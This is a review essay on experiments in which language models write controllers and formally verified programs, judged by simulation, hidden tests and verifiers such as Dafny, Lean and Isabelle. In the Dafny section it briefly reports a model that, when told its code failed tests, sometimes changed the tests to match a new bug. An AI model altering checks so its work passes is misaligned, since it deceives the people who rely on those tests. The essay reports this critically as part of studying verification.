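GPT-4 and the open models that Nouri and colleagues compared are now several generations old. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026), language models wrote controllers that steer a ground robot around fixed obstacles, and a second model revised the instructions after each round of tests. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded by the fifth round, Claude Opus 4.5 by the sixth and GPT-4.1 by the seventh, while GPT-4o needed 15. These results come from single simple tasks, but they suggest that better models need fewer rounds of feedback.

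In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a small neural network that steered one tractor and asked them to adapt it to another with slower steering. The models had to edit the network's 253 weights directly, which is more unusual than editing code, but they could use simulation results in the same way. Without simulation, Fable succeeded only occasionally. With 25 simulated evaluations, both models repaired the network in a single session. The prompts for the sessions with feedback also presented the task in terms of control theory, so the improvement may not be due to simulation alone.

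Oksanen then tried the models' controllers on the real tractor. The controllers steered it without human intervention, with errors about as large as those of pure pursuit, a classic steering method. This is better evidence that the simulator is realistic than any number of passes in simulation. But this simulator was much easier to get right than one for motorway driving would be, because the simulated tractor moved at 1 m/s along lines and arcs with no traffic, and its steering delay came from measurements of the real machine.

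In one experiment, a language model made a repair tool less effective. The tool, FlowRepair, works on Stateflow, a widely used notation that describes control logic as states and the transitions between them. It makes small edits to a faulty Stateflow model and simulates each one. It keeps and builds on edits that make the failure shorter, milder or later, even if they don't remove it. In *Hype Meets Reality*, Irshad, Valle and colleagues (2026) replaced ten of the tool's 15 kinds of edit with a language model. Within the same time limit, the original tool correctly repaired 16 of 19 faulty models of pacemakers, fridges, doors and lifts. The version with GPT-5.5 repaired four, and the prompt had given the fix for one of those as an example.

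The language model received the text of one state or transition and a list of variables, but never the simulation results. Irshad and colleagues give this as one reason it did poorly. It can't be the whole explanation, because FlowRepair's own edits don't use the results either. Both versions use them only to choose which edits to keep. The original edits were small and of the right kind, such as replacing $>$ with $\geq$, so more of the simulation time went on plausible repairs. However, GPT-5.5 repaired one pacemaker fault that the original tool never fixed, by working out a missing formula from its surroundings.

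### Tests the model has not seen

In the Stateflow experiment, an engineer inspected every repair that passed the simulated tests. For two of the lift models, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini produced repairs that passed but were wrong. FlowRepair had the same problem, finding passing repairs for 18 models but correct ones for only 16. Inspection by hand takes a lot of work, though, and Irshad and colleagues had to go through 1,724 repairs.

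Hiding some tests from the model takes less work. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) did this with three recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5. Each worked as a coding agent, able to write programs, run simulations and revise its code without help. It had an hour to produce a controller as a single Python file. The 44 tasks ranged from controlling a line of 20 vehicles with delayed and noisy sensors to making a humanoid walk. The agent could test its code on five seeds, which are numbers that fix the starting position and random disturbances of a simulation run. The final grade came from other seeds (40 in the walking tasks), and the controller usually had to succeed on at least 90% of them.

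Of 330 sessions, 215 passed the final test and 115 failed. In 42 of the failures, the agent's last run on the five visible seeds had met the target, so a repair loop that tested only those scenarios would have accepted all 42 controllers. If every session that passed the final test had also passed the visible one, about one in six of the controllers that loop accepted would have failed the final test. Wei and colleagues calculate that five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 40 clean runs with a rate of up to about 7%.

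New seeds test a controller on new disturbances but not on a different machine. Three sessions produced humanoid controllers that scored at least 90% as well as one trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a controller over millions of simulated steps. With all three, the robot fell when Wei and colleagues made its motors 20% weaker. When the task required the controller to cope with such changes, two of nine sessions produced one that did and still reached the 90% level. Agents can make a controller robust, but they mostly did so only when the task required it. The requirements for a braking function should therefore include wet roads.

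The agents did better on familiar problems. For the line of vehicles, they usually wrote a standard textbook form of cooperative cruise control, and it passed in 47 of 53 sessions. Wei and colleagues also found more benefit in building on existing code than Nouri and colleagues had. Agents that started from an empty controller got the humanoid to walk briskly in four of nine sessions and fast in two of ten. Those that started from a controller that had passed the next easier task succeeded in seven of eight and seven of nine sessions, respectively.

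### Searching for scenarios that fail

Random seeds are an inefficient way to find rare failures. In falsification, a more direct method, a program searches for an input that makes the system break a formal requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a language model for this search. In one example, the requirement is that a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The model proposes ten numbers that set the throttle and brakes at different times. The simulator runs them, and a monitor computes the robustness, which measures how far the run stayed from breaking the requirement. A top speed of 110 gives a robustness of 10, and a top speed of 125 gives −5. The model then receives its ten most recent attempts with their robustness values and proposes another. The search stops when the robustness is negative.

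Robustness distinguishes a narrow pass from a comfortable one, so the search can use each result to choose the next simulation. An input with negative robustness is a counterexample like one from a verifier, but it applies to the simulated system. Even if the search finds no counterexample, a failing input may still exist.

A single failure can also be used to generate further tests. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from driving-software failures found by randomly changing scenarios. It extracts the cause of each failure and uses a language model to vary the other road users, the routes and the weather around it. A new scenario helps only if it still triggers the original fault. The share that strictly did so rose by 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance ($p = 0.104$). With borderline cases included, the rise was a more convincing 10.6 points ($p = 0.011$). A team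 could keep some of these variants out of the repair loop and use them to check whether a correction had fixed the cause or only the original scenario.

Writing new scenarios is harder. In *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026), a language model turned written requirements for emergency braking into tests for CARLA. Its first-attempt success rate fell from 80% to 10% when related sensor requirements appeared in shuffled order. For scenarios with pedestrians, it failed even with ten attempts, because the pedestrian and the car have to reach the same place at the same time. A repair loop that relied on such a model for its scenarios might never test the braking function on a pedestrian.

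An automated loop can still improve a system considerably if it has enough scenarios. *PlannerForge* (2026) uses language-model agents to create and select scenarios, run them and then tune a planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path. In a test with a sample size of 400, tuning raised the planner's success rate from 50.4% to 70.2% and cut collisions from 19.0% to 8.4%, which is still about one in twelve.

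### Industrial controllers, where simulation meets formal checks

Factories use programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and operate motors, conveyors and grippers. A typical mistake is to command a gripper to close, wait for a fixed time and then lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that runs generated programs against simulated equipment to catch such mistakes. It has 100 tasks and tests each under several conditions, such as slower devices or different starting positions, for 473 cases in total. The models never see the exact conditions.

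With one attempt and no feedback, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases, 84% of the medium ones and 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. On hard tasks that involve positioning machinery, its programs also broke a safety rule in 65% of the cases that ran. The older GPT-4o completed none of the hard cases. On easy cases that involve moving workpieces, GPT-4o completed about 10% and GPT-5.5 completed 98%.

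Kim and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 four published workflows that check and revise a program before submitting it, with methods such as compilation and formal verification. They used the simulated equipment only to grade the final programs. The workflows did not consistently improve the results. On the hard positioning tasks, direct generation succeeded in 23% of cases, while two of the workflows succeeded in 12.5% and the other two in none. The original workflows might do better, because Kim and colleagues had to adapt them to the benchmark and limit their budgets. The experiment still shows that a program can pass such checks and fail at its task.

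In one case, a workflow called Agents4PLC generated a program that hands a workpiece to a receiving device, along with formal properties for the program to satisfy. Both the program and the properties required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go. In the simulated plant, the receiver could confirm only after the gripper had let go, so the program waited forever. The program still satisfied its formal properties because they were based on the same misunderstanding of the sensor. Kim and colleagues had built the simulator independently of the generated code, so it exposed the mistake.

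The simulated plant could contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues had four practitioners review the tasks and wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs, all of which the grader caught. But they have not compared the plant's behaviour with measurements from real equipment, and the simulation leaves out contact forces.

A simulator can also check a language model's decisions while a plant is running. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), language-model agents propose actions to recover from a fault, a simulation tests them, and the agents receive any violated limits as feedback and try again. If they find no safe plan in time, the plant's safety system takes over. This fallback offers less protection when the simulator wrongly approves a plan.

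A formal check can cover every state of the modelled system. *BarrierBench* (2025) has language models write barrier certificates, which do for a physical system roughly what a loop invariant does for a program. A certificate is a function that is at most zero wherever the system may start, positive wherever it is unsafe, and unable to go from zero or below to positive as the system runs. For the braking car, $v^2/(2b) - d$ is such a function as long as the car brakes in time. The language model proposes a certificate, a verifier checks it, and the language model revises it if the check fails. On 100 systems, some of which also needed a controller, this loop succeeded 90% of the time. Each success covers all the modelled starting states without anyone having to choose scenarios, but it still depends on equations that describe the real machine well enough, which someone has to supply.

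## Experiments that write a specification or proof before the final code

In most of the experiments above, the language model wrote the controller first and a simulator then tested it. Other researchers had the model start with something a verifier can check, such as a contract, a proof plan or a program in a verification-aware language. The model either derived the final code from this or wrote the two together.

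### Dafny behind the scenes

Someone who asks a chatbot for Python usually can't read Dafny. Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, describe a prototype that uses Dafny without ever showing it. The prototype, which they built at Amazon on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, works as follows:

1. The user describes the task in ordinary language.
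2. The model writes a specification in Dafny and describes it back to the user in ordinary language. They discuss it until the user agrees.
3. The model writes the Dafny code, with the invariants and assertions its proof needs. The verifier returns any errors and the model tries again, without involving the user.
4. Dafny generates extra unit tests, and its compiler translates the accepted program into Python.

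The running example is a number sequence that starts 0, 0, 1, with each later term the sum of the previous three. When the researchers asked a model for Python directly, it wrote a loop that tracked the last three terms correctly but returned the oldest instead of the newest. When told that its code failed the tests, the model sometimes fixed it, but occasionally added a new bug and changed the tests to match. With Dafny, the postcondition requires the loop to return the same value as a short recursive definition of the sequence that the user has already approved.

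The researchers also tried a request with a typo that made each term depend on the term four places back instead of three, which left the fourth term undefined. In its summary, the chatbot included an extra starting value and described it as implicit in the request. With that value, the definition passed the verifier but defined the wrong sequence. The user noticed the extra value in the summary and pointed out the typo. A reader could easily miss such a line in a specification with fifty clauses instead of five.

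The summary also has to match the hidden Dafny program. To check this, the prototype has a language model write a second Dafny program from the summary, then has a language model judge whether the two programs are equivalent. So the connection between what the user approved and what Dafny checked depends on a language model's judgment.

Dafny accepted the prototype's programs for 144 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, and 127 of these programs passed all the tests, or 77% of all tasks. The same model reached 86% when it wrote Python directly. If the prototype used direct Python whenever Dafny didn't accept a program, the rate would be about 88%. Li and colleagues find this promising because models have seen so little Dafny. They counted 409 GitHub repositories with Dafny code and over 15 million with Python.

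The 17 programs that passed the verifier and failed the tests matter more for safety. About half used a wrong algorithm. The others failed mostly because the prompt was ambiguous or because Dafny's data types didn't match Python's. A wrong algorithm can pass the verifier if the specification is too weak to exclude it. The published example that shows the model how to set up a task has an English description and some tests, but no postcondition. For such a task, Dafny would prove that the program doesn't crash and that its loops end, but not that it gives the right answer.

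Mistakes can also enter after the proof. Dafny's compiler produces Python that is hard to read, so the chatbot used a language model to tidy it, without any check that the tidied version did the same thing. For the benchmark, the researchers used the compiler's output with only small adjustments. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold for the running system. It included the compiler in both cases and, for the chatbot, the language model that tidied the code.

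### Deriving a square root

The Dafny prototype writes a whole program before the verifier sees any of it. Formal refinement, the approach of the B method, checks each small step instead. The notation $[P, Q]$ stands for a piece of program that nobody has written yet, which must take any state satisfying the precondition $P$ to one satisfying the postcondition $Q$. A refinement law allows a developer to replace it with code or with smaller pieces. Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, use several such laws, including these:

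- **Assignment.** $[P, Q]$ can become $x := E$ if $P$ implies $Q$ with $E$ written in place of $x$.
- **Sequence.** $[P, Q]$ can become $[P, M]$ followed by $[M, Q]$, where $M$ is a condition that the developer chooses.
- **Loop.** $[I,\ I \wedge \neg G]$ can become a loop that runs while $G$ holds and whose body is $[I \wedge G,\ I \wedge 0 \leq V < V_0]$. Here $I$ is the loop invariant, $V$ is a whole-number expression called the variant, and $V_0$ is its value at the start of the pass. The variant falls on every pass and never goes below zero, so the loop must end.

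Suppose the task is to find the square root of a whole number $N$, rounded down. The derivation uses two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, neither of them negative, which close in on the answer from below and above. The specification is

$$[\,N \geq 0,\;\; x^2 \leq N < y^2 \,\wedge\, y = x + 1\,]$$

1. The sequence law splits this in two, with $x^2 \leq N < y^2$ as the condition in between.
2. For the first part, the assignment law allows $x := 0$ and $y := N + 1$. The proof obligation is that $0 \leq N < (N+1)^2$ whenever $N \geq 0$, which is true.
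3. For the second part, the loop law applies. The invariant is $x^2 \leq N < y^2$, the loop runs while $y \neq x + 1$, and the variant is $y - x$.
4. The loop body takes the midpoint $m$ of $x$ and $y$, rounded down. If $m^2 > N$, it sets $y$ to $m$, and otherwise it sets $x$ to $m$. Both choices preserve the invariant. Inside the loop $y$ is at least $x + 2$, so $m$ lies strictly between them and the gap shrinks.

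In Python, the result is:

```
x, y = 0, N + 1
while y != x + 1:
    m = (x + y) // 2
    if m * m > N:
        y = m
    else:
        x = m
```

For $N = 10$, the pair $(x, y)$ goes from (0, 11) to (0, 5), (2, 5), (3, 5) and finally (3, 4), so the answer is 3.

If a language model had started with $y := N$, which looks just as reasonable, the obligation in step 2 would become $0 \leq N < N^2$, which is false for 0 and 1. For $N = 1$, the loop would stop at once with the answer 0. The prover would reject the assignment before anyone had written the loop. GPT-4 and GitHub's Copilot made this mistake when Cai and colleagues asked them for square roots of real numbers, and their programs failed for $N$ below 1. When told about the fault, GPT-4 corrected it, but its new program never finishes for some inputs, such as 5, because rounding stops the estimate from improving before it satisfies the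 exit condition.

### Letting the model choose the steps

Refinement has always taken a lot of manual work, which *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes as a long-standing barrier to using it on larger systems. Cai and colleagues' tool, LLM4PR, uses a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on refinement examples. The model chooses a law and supplies what the law needs, such as the condition in the middle of a sequence or the expression in an assignment. Ordinary software then works out the proof obligation and the remaining specifications, and automatic provers try to prove the obligation. The tool keeps the step only if they succeed. If they fail, the model receives the error, with a counterexample where there is one, and tries again. After several failures, the tool goes back one step and the model picks another law.

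Cai and colleagues tested the tool on HumanEval, using both the original tests and EvalPlus, an extended set with over 80 times as many. They could not express seven of the 164 tasks formally.

| System | Given | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | English | 145 of 164 | 128 of 164 |
| GPT-4 | English and a formal specification | 148 of 157 | 142 of 157 |
| LLM4PR | Formal specification | 150 of 157 | 150 of 157 |

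LLM4PR's pass rate did not fall on the harder, extended tests, as one would hope of proved code. But much of its advantage over plain GPT-4 seems to come from the formal specification. On the extended tests, adding a specification raised GPT-4's pass rate from 78% to 90%, and refinement and proof raised it to 96%. Leaving out the seven awkward tasks may also have helped a little. The specifications also took human work. GPT-4 translated only 115 of the 157 tasks correctly, and people checked all of them.

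LLM4PR also accepts some loops without a proof that they end. Such a program is "partially correct", meaning that any answer it gives is right, but it may never give one. For loops over real numbers, the tool can add a check that stops the program if the variant no longer changes, which would catch the endless loop when computing the square root of 5. In a braking function, stopping with an error is safer than running forever only if something else then applies the brakes.

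The laws are part of the trusted base. Cai and colleagues derive one for splitting a specification more flexibly, but an implication in it is reversed in the paper. As printed, the law would let a program that does nothing meet any specification. This is probably a misprint, since their proof relies on the correct direction, but the same error in the tool's software could make it accept wrong code.

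That risk grows when a tool can add its own laws. *Refine4LLM* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that learns new refinement laws and adds them to its library. It uses the proof assistant Coq with four automatic provers, and the experiments used GPT-4 Turbo. The successor generated more robust code than the systems it was compared with and reduced refinement and verification time. A learned law can safely save time if the tool proves it from the basic laws before using it.

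### Filling in single statements

In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues gave the model a much smaller task. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they develop WebCorC, a tool in which a developer applies the refinement laws by hand and writes the intermediate conditions and loop invariants. The remaining gaps are short pieces of code, usually an assignment or a method call, each with its own precondition and postcondition. In the study, a language model filled these gaps in Java, and the verifier KeY checked each answer.

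The researchers took 57 gaps from 15 methods in earlier case studies, such as finding the largest element of an array, inserting into a sorted list and updating a bank account. Each of four models tried to fill each gap ten times, without feedback. An older technique, which searches systematically for code that meets the specification, filled six of the 57.

| Model | Verified, of 570 runs | No code returned | Wrong object reference | Correct, but KeY could not prove it | Other wrong code |
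|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 450 (79%) | 30 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 410 (72%) | 12 | 68 | 17 | 63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 393 (69%) | 95 | 29 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 384 (67%) | 124 | 6 | 30 | 26 |

These scores are modest for recent models filling gaps that mostly need a line or two of code. The prompt may be partly responsible, because the researchers did not fully optimise it and it did not let the models explain an empty answer. They also report 80.7% for Claude, which counts the ten runs that KeY couldn't verify but they judged correct by hand. All the correct but unproved answers involved a recursive call in a factorial function, which KeY could not handle automatically. A project that requires a proof would have to count them as failures.

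Trying again with the same model rarely helped. For 45 of the 57 gaps, Claude was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten. Trying another model might work better. On three gaps in list-insertion methods, Claude failed in all 30 runs and Gemini succeeded in all 30. Since KeY applies the same test to every answer, a team could try other models on a failed gap without weakening the guarantee.

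The developer still had to do the most demanding parts. Someone who can write the invariant for a loop can usually write the assignment inside it, so filling the gaps saves less work than you might expect from the percentages. For future work, Kodetzki and colleagues propose choosing the refinement steps automatically, which LLM4PR already attempts, and returning KeY's errors to the model.

### Planning the program and the proof together

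A correct program can still be awkward to prove correct. *P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a non-empty list. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and no number in the list exceeds it.

A function can find the largest number in a list recursively, by comparing the first number with the largest of the rest and returning the greater. The proof has the same structure, showing that if the result is right for the rest of the list, it is right for the whole list.

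The alternative is to go through the list and remember the largest number so far. This version is shorter, and many programmers would prefer it. But the postcondition no longer works as the induction hypothesis, because the remembered number may not occur in the rest of the list. The proof needs a more general lemma, which states that for any starting number and any list, the function returns the largest value among that number and the list's elements. Nothing in the specification suggests this lemma, so a model that has already written the shorter program must find it or start again.

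Dijkstra's advice was to let program and proof grow hand in hand, and the P³ system applies it to a language-model agent working in Lean:

1. The agent proposes several plans. Each restates the contract and sets out how the program will divide up the task, which library functions and existing lemmas it will use, and which invariants, cases and new lemmas the proof will need.
2. It rejects plans whose program and proof don't fit together, and chooses the one that should need the least proof work.
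3. It writes the program in full and the proof with gaps, both according to the plan.
4. It fills the gaps using Lean's error messages. It repairs small errors on the spot, but goes back to planning if the proof turns out to need a lemma or an algorithm that the plan didn't include.

The researchers compared P³ with an agent that had Lean but no particular method, and with one told to write the program first and then the proof. They used four models and three benchmarks. Verina and AlgoVeri contain mostly textbook algorithms. The researchers built the third, Lean4Commit0, from the core functions of 108 open-source libraries. Each attempt could cost up to $30 and take up to three hours. P³ solved the most tasks in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of the two alternatives. With Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers also tested an agent that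 planned the program but was not allowed to plan the proof:

| Benchmark | Tasks | No set method | Program first | Plan for the program only | P³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 | 68.8% | 68.3% | 69.8% | 74.6% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 39.0% | 40.3% | 44.8% | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0 | 108 | 13.9% | 17.6% | 13.9% | 22.2% |

On Lean4Commit0, planning only the program did worse than writing it straight away. Many of these tasks include theorems that connect several functions, which may be hard to prove if an agent designs each function separately. In one task, a forward search and a backward search through the same data must agree on whether a byte occurs. Of the three methods in the main comparison, only P³ solved this task with Opus 4.7.

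Each agent attempted each task only once, and a gap of 4.6 points on Lean4Commit0 is only five tasks, so the result of any single comparison could be luck. P³ coming first in all 12 comparisons is less likely to be luck, although the comparisons share tasks and are not independent. On the most expensive quarter of the tasks, P³ also cost 3% to 40% less than the cheaper alternative. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute only four of Opus 4.7's 48 failures on Verina to an inadequate plan, so better plans alone probably wouldn't solve many of the remaining tasks.

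Choosing the plan with the easiest proof can make the program slower. One AlgoVeri task is to delete an element from a red-black tree, a data structure that keeps itself balanced so that searches stay fast. One attempt wrote the program first, deleting the element in place, and reached 6,344 lines without a complete proof. P³ instead rebuilt the tree from the remaining elements and finished in 1,105 lines. But rebuilding a large tree takes much longer than removing one element, and a braking controller that must respond every few milliseconds might not have that time. Because a specification may not limit running time, and agents sometimes satisfied one with impractically slow programs, the researchers gave every task an English instruction about the algorithm or its running time. They counted a solution only if it followed this instruction, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

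### Learning from accepted proofs, and guarding dangerous calls

Models have little verified code to learn from, which is a problem for all these methods. AlphaVerus (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) uses a language model to produce more of this code. The model translates verified Dafny programs into Verus, a verification-aware form of Rust. The Verus verifier checks each translation, and the system uses the error messages to search for repairs. Accepted translations become examples in later prompts, so the model improves without any change to its weights. With this method, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B generated verified solutions to some HumanEval tasks.

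AlphaVerus filters out translations whose specification or code no longer matches the original task, because accepting weakened specifications would teach the model to pass verification by weakening them. The proved program is in Rust, so unlike a Dafny program it does not have to be translated into another language, though the method still relies on the Rust compiler.

Proof-carrying code completions need much smaller specifications. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford attach a precondition to each dangerous call, such as one that opens a file, and the model's code must come with a proof that the precondition holds wherever it makes the call. In their prototype, this ruled out file names containing "../". Programmers can write the precondition once and reuse it in every program that opens files, but the proof covers only safe use of the call, so the rest of the program could still do the wrong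 thing.

### The work that remains for people

The designs differ most in who writes the specification and in what happens when the proof fails:

| Design | Who writes the specification | If no proof is found |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny prototype | The model, and the user approves an English summary | Could fall back on unverified Python |
| LLM4PR | The model can draft it, and a person checks the formal text | Goes back a step and tries another law, or a person helps |
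| WebCorC | The developer, including every intermediate condition | The developer changes the code or the conditions |
| P³ | It comes with the task | Makes a new plan until the budget runs out |
| AlphaVerus | The model translates an existing one | Tries repairs, then discards the program |
| Proof-carrying completions | People, once for each dangerous call | The user can reject the code |

In a safety-critical system, falling back on unverified Python would mean using unproved code for the tasks on which the proof failed, though the fallback is sensible for everyday scripts. When railway engineers used the B method, people proved what the tool could not. LLM4PR also allows this, by letting a user choose a refinement law or work on the proof.

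Checking a specification takes either a reader who understands it or something to compare it with. For Lean4Commit0, the researchers automated most of the comparison. They ran each original library and required the specification to accept its results. They then introduced faults into the library, and the specification rejected the results of 98.6% of the faulty versions. This method works well when a trusted program already exists. A new braking function has no earlier program to compare against, so engineers would have to read the specification itself, and an English summary from a language model may not be enough.

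In these experiments, the models wrote solutions to short Python tasks, textbook algorithms, library functions, and code for lists and bank accounts. None of the experiments produced a controller for a physical machine. Lean4Commit0 is the closest to working software, but most of its tasks come from Python libraries, and the researchers selected core functions rather than whole systems.

A controller would also need laws that these tools lack. The loop law above requires every loop to end, but a braking controller's main loop has to run for as long as the car is on. Each pass through the loop still has to finish and preserve an invariant such as $v^2/(2b) \leq d$. Because the car keeps moving between passes, a tool would also need a law for continuous motion, based on the kind of reasoning KeYmaera uses.

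## Experiments that repair ordinary code from verifier failures

Companies that build safety-critical systems in C, C++ or Java have built their tests, tools and certification routines around those languages, so they can't easily switch to Dafny or Lean. A language model can instead write ordinary code, which other software checks formally, returning each failure to the model as an instruction. The most complete example is Forge, by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind ControlHarbor. In their experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote Java, a chain of translators derived formal models from it, and three verifiers checked those models, which the developer never has to read.

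### One requirement through Forge

One of Forge's test systems is SRanger, a small ground robot. It drives forward, turns on the spot when an obstacle comes within a threshold distance, and stops permanently when it receives an end-of-task command. Its three modes are Moving, Turning and Final. A simplified version of its controller shows what happens to the requirement to turn away from obstacles.

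1. **Java.** The model writes the program in stages, from the overall architecture down to the controller, and a developer can review each stage. The model also records which requirement each part implements. The code for the Moving mode might be:

```
boolean endTask = event instanceof EndTask;
boolean obstacleNear = distance < THRESHOLD;

if (mode == Mode.MOVING) {
    if (endTask) {
        mode = Mode.FINAL;
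    } else if (obstacleNear) {
        mode = Mode.TURNING;
    }
}
```

2. **Quick checks.** Forge compiles the program, looks for requirements with no code and code with no requirement, and checks that the program follows its coding rules.
3. **State machine.** A script turns each mode into a state and each inner branch into a transition with a condition. The result is a model in RoboChart, a notation for robot controllers.
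4. **Formal artefacts.** Forge generates a Dafny contract for each transition directly from the Java. Here the contract is that if the robot was moving and an obstacle was near, it must now be turning. From the state machine, Forge generates a description in CSP, a notation for processes that exchange events, and a theory for the proof assistant Isabelle.
5. **Verification.** Dafny checks the contracts. The model checker FDR4 looks for deadlocks, in which the controller can accept no further event, and for endless loops of internal steps. Isabelle has to prove that every state has an operation available and that each operation preserves certain invariants.
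6. **Fix instruction.** Dafny rejects the contract above. If the end-of-task command arrives while an obstacle is near, the first branch runs and the robot goes to Final instead of Turning. Forge traces the failed contract back to the Java method and tells the model to tie the transition to a particular event.

The model might then change the second condition to `tick && obstacleNear`, where a tick is a timer event. One event can't be both a tick and an end-of-task command, so the new contract holds. Wei and colleagues report that the most common contract failure is this kind of conflict, where a higher-priority branch overrides a transition.

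### Restricted Java and an empty final mode

The script in step 3 can recover a state machine only from code with a particular shape. The controller must have a single method that handles events. In that method, an outer if-else chain must select the mode and an inner one the transition, in order of priority. Each condition must be named before the chain starts. The rules forbid lambdas, streams and several other constructs of modern Java, either because RoboChart has no equivalent or because the translator has no rule for them. Forge restricts the language to make translation possible, whereas MISRA and similar standards do so to prevent dangerous behaviour in the running program. Claude followed the rules with little difficulty, but nobody has yet tested other models on them.

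The three verifiers detect different faults. Another test system, the Chemical Detector, is a robot that searches for the source of a gas leak. Its gas-analysis controller ends in a mode called Final, and the first version of the code left that mode empty. Dafny accepted this because a mode with no transitions has no contract to break, and FDR4 accepted it too. Isabelle could not complete its proof because no operation covered the case where the controller was in Final. Following the fix instruction, Claude added a branch that stays in Final on every tick, and the proof then succeeded.

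This example shows that the tools define deadlock differently. Two of them did not report the empty mode. It was harmless in the Java program, and the repair added a step that does nothing.

A verifier can also pass code because of a vacuous proof, one that establishes nothing useful about the code. Forge's original templates produced some vacuous proofs because the Dafny validity condition and the Isabelle invariant were both just "true". Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates and added an audit that looks for both patterns, and it found neither in the later experiments. The audit wouldn't catch an invariant that is longer than "true" but just as easy to satisfy.

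### Fifteen successes in fifteen runs

The third test system, the Last Response Engine, is a safety controller for an autonomous underwater vehicle that can override the operator to avoid a collision. Wei and colleagues ran all three systems under three conditions:

| | SRanger | Last Response Engine | Chemical Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Controllers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
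| Modes | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Verified with the full loop | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rounds needed | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Verified in a single pass | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Verified without verifier feedback | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With the full loop, 12 runs needed two rounds and three runs needed three rounds. The checks took about one to 15 minutes per run, not counting the time Claude spent writing. No correction made the code fail a check it had passed in an earlier round, whereas some of the lane-change corrections in Nouri and colleagues' experiment did.

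Wei and colleagues conclude from these results that the loop is necessary and that it succeeds because of the verifiers' feedback, not repetition alone. The single-pass result of 0 of 30 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. On SRanger, all ten programs contained the same name collision over the reserved word "clock". Dafny and Isabelle failed on all ten, while FDR4 passed them all. One naming rule in the prompt might have prevented the collision, so these are closer to one failure than to ten. All ten Chemical Detector programs failed to compile, so no verifier checked them. Of the ten Last Response Engine programs, one didn't compile and one failed during translation, so a verifier may have found a fault in the controller's logic in only eight of the 30 runs.

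The single-pass results also differ from those of the first rounds of the full loop, although Claude had no feedback in either. In at least four of the five full-loop runs on the Chemical Detector, the first program compiled, since it went on to fail a verifier, but none of the ten single-pass programs compiled. The prompts or the set-up probably differed, so the two experiments are hard to compare directly. In the fifth Chemical Detector run, the only recorded failure was in one of the quick checks, so that run succeeded without any verifier feedback.

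The runs without verifier feedback are a better control. Claude still received the results of compilation, the coding-rule checks and the translation, but not the verifiers' results. All 15 final programs failed at least one verifier. However, these runs ended as soon as the visible checks passed, which took one round in five cases and two in the other ten, while the full loop always took at least two. Some of the programs might have passed with more attempts, although in nine of the ten two-round runs, the program failed exactly the same verifiers both times. A fairer test would give both groups the same number of rounds and tell one group only that verification had failed. The experiment does show that Claude rarely satisfies these verifiers without their feedback, but not that the repaired controllers are safer.

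In the control experiment, verification failed only in Dafny for six of the 15 final programs, only in Isabelle for two, and only in FDR4 for none. Leaving out either Dafny or Isabelle would therefore have let faulty code through.

FDR4 also checked a very small model. It requires finite ranges, and Wei and colleagues limited the variables to 0 and 1, describing them as "boolean-like". The check then finished in seconds. This limit is harmless for variables that really are yes-or-no values. But if a variable stood for a distance in metres, a condition such as "distance below 3" would be true in every state FDR4 examined, and FDR4 would miss a deadlock beyond 3 metres.

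### Where the proof obligations come from

To prove that the robot turns when it should, a verifier needs a statement of when it should turn. Forge takes this statement from the Java program when it generates the Dafny contracts. If the requirement sets the threshold at 50 centimetres but the language model writes 5, Forge generates a contract that requires the robot to turn at 5 centimetres, and the program meets it. Dafny still checks whether one branch overrides another, which is a source of errors, but it doesn't compare the branches with the requirement.

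Forge regenerates the contracts after each repair, so a repair can also change what Dafny has to prove. In the simplified example, the first contract required the robot to turn whenever an obstacle was near, while the second required this only when a tick arrived. The new program passed partly because its contract was weaker. If ticks arrive every few milliseconds, this makes no practical difference, but if they arrive once a second, the robot could hit the obstacle before it turns. None of the three verifiers would detect this, because the generated models don't specify a maximum delay.

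Freedom from deadlock is independent of the code, but almost any controller needs it, so checking for it does little to show that SRanger meets its 23 requirements. Forge uses those requirements in the prompt and in the coverage check, which relies on the model's own record of what it implemented. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this check catches missing implementations but not incorrect ones. So when the Chemical Detector passes all the checks, an engineer knows that its modes fit together, but not that it meets its 81 requirements.

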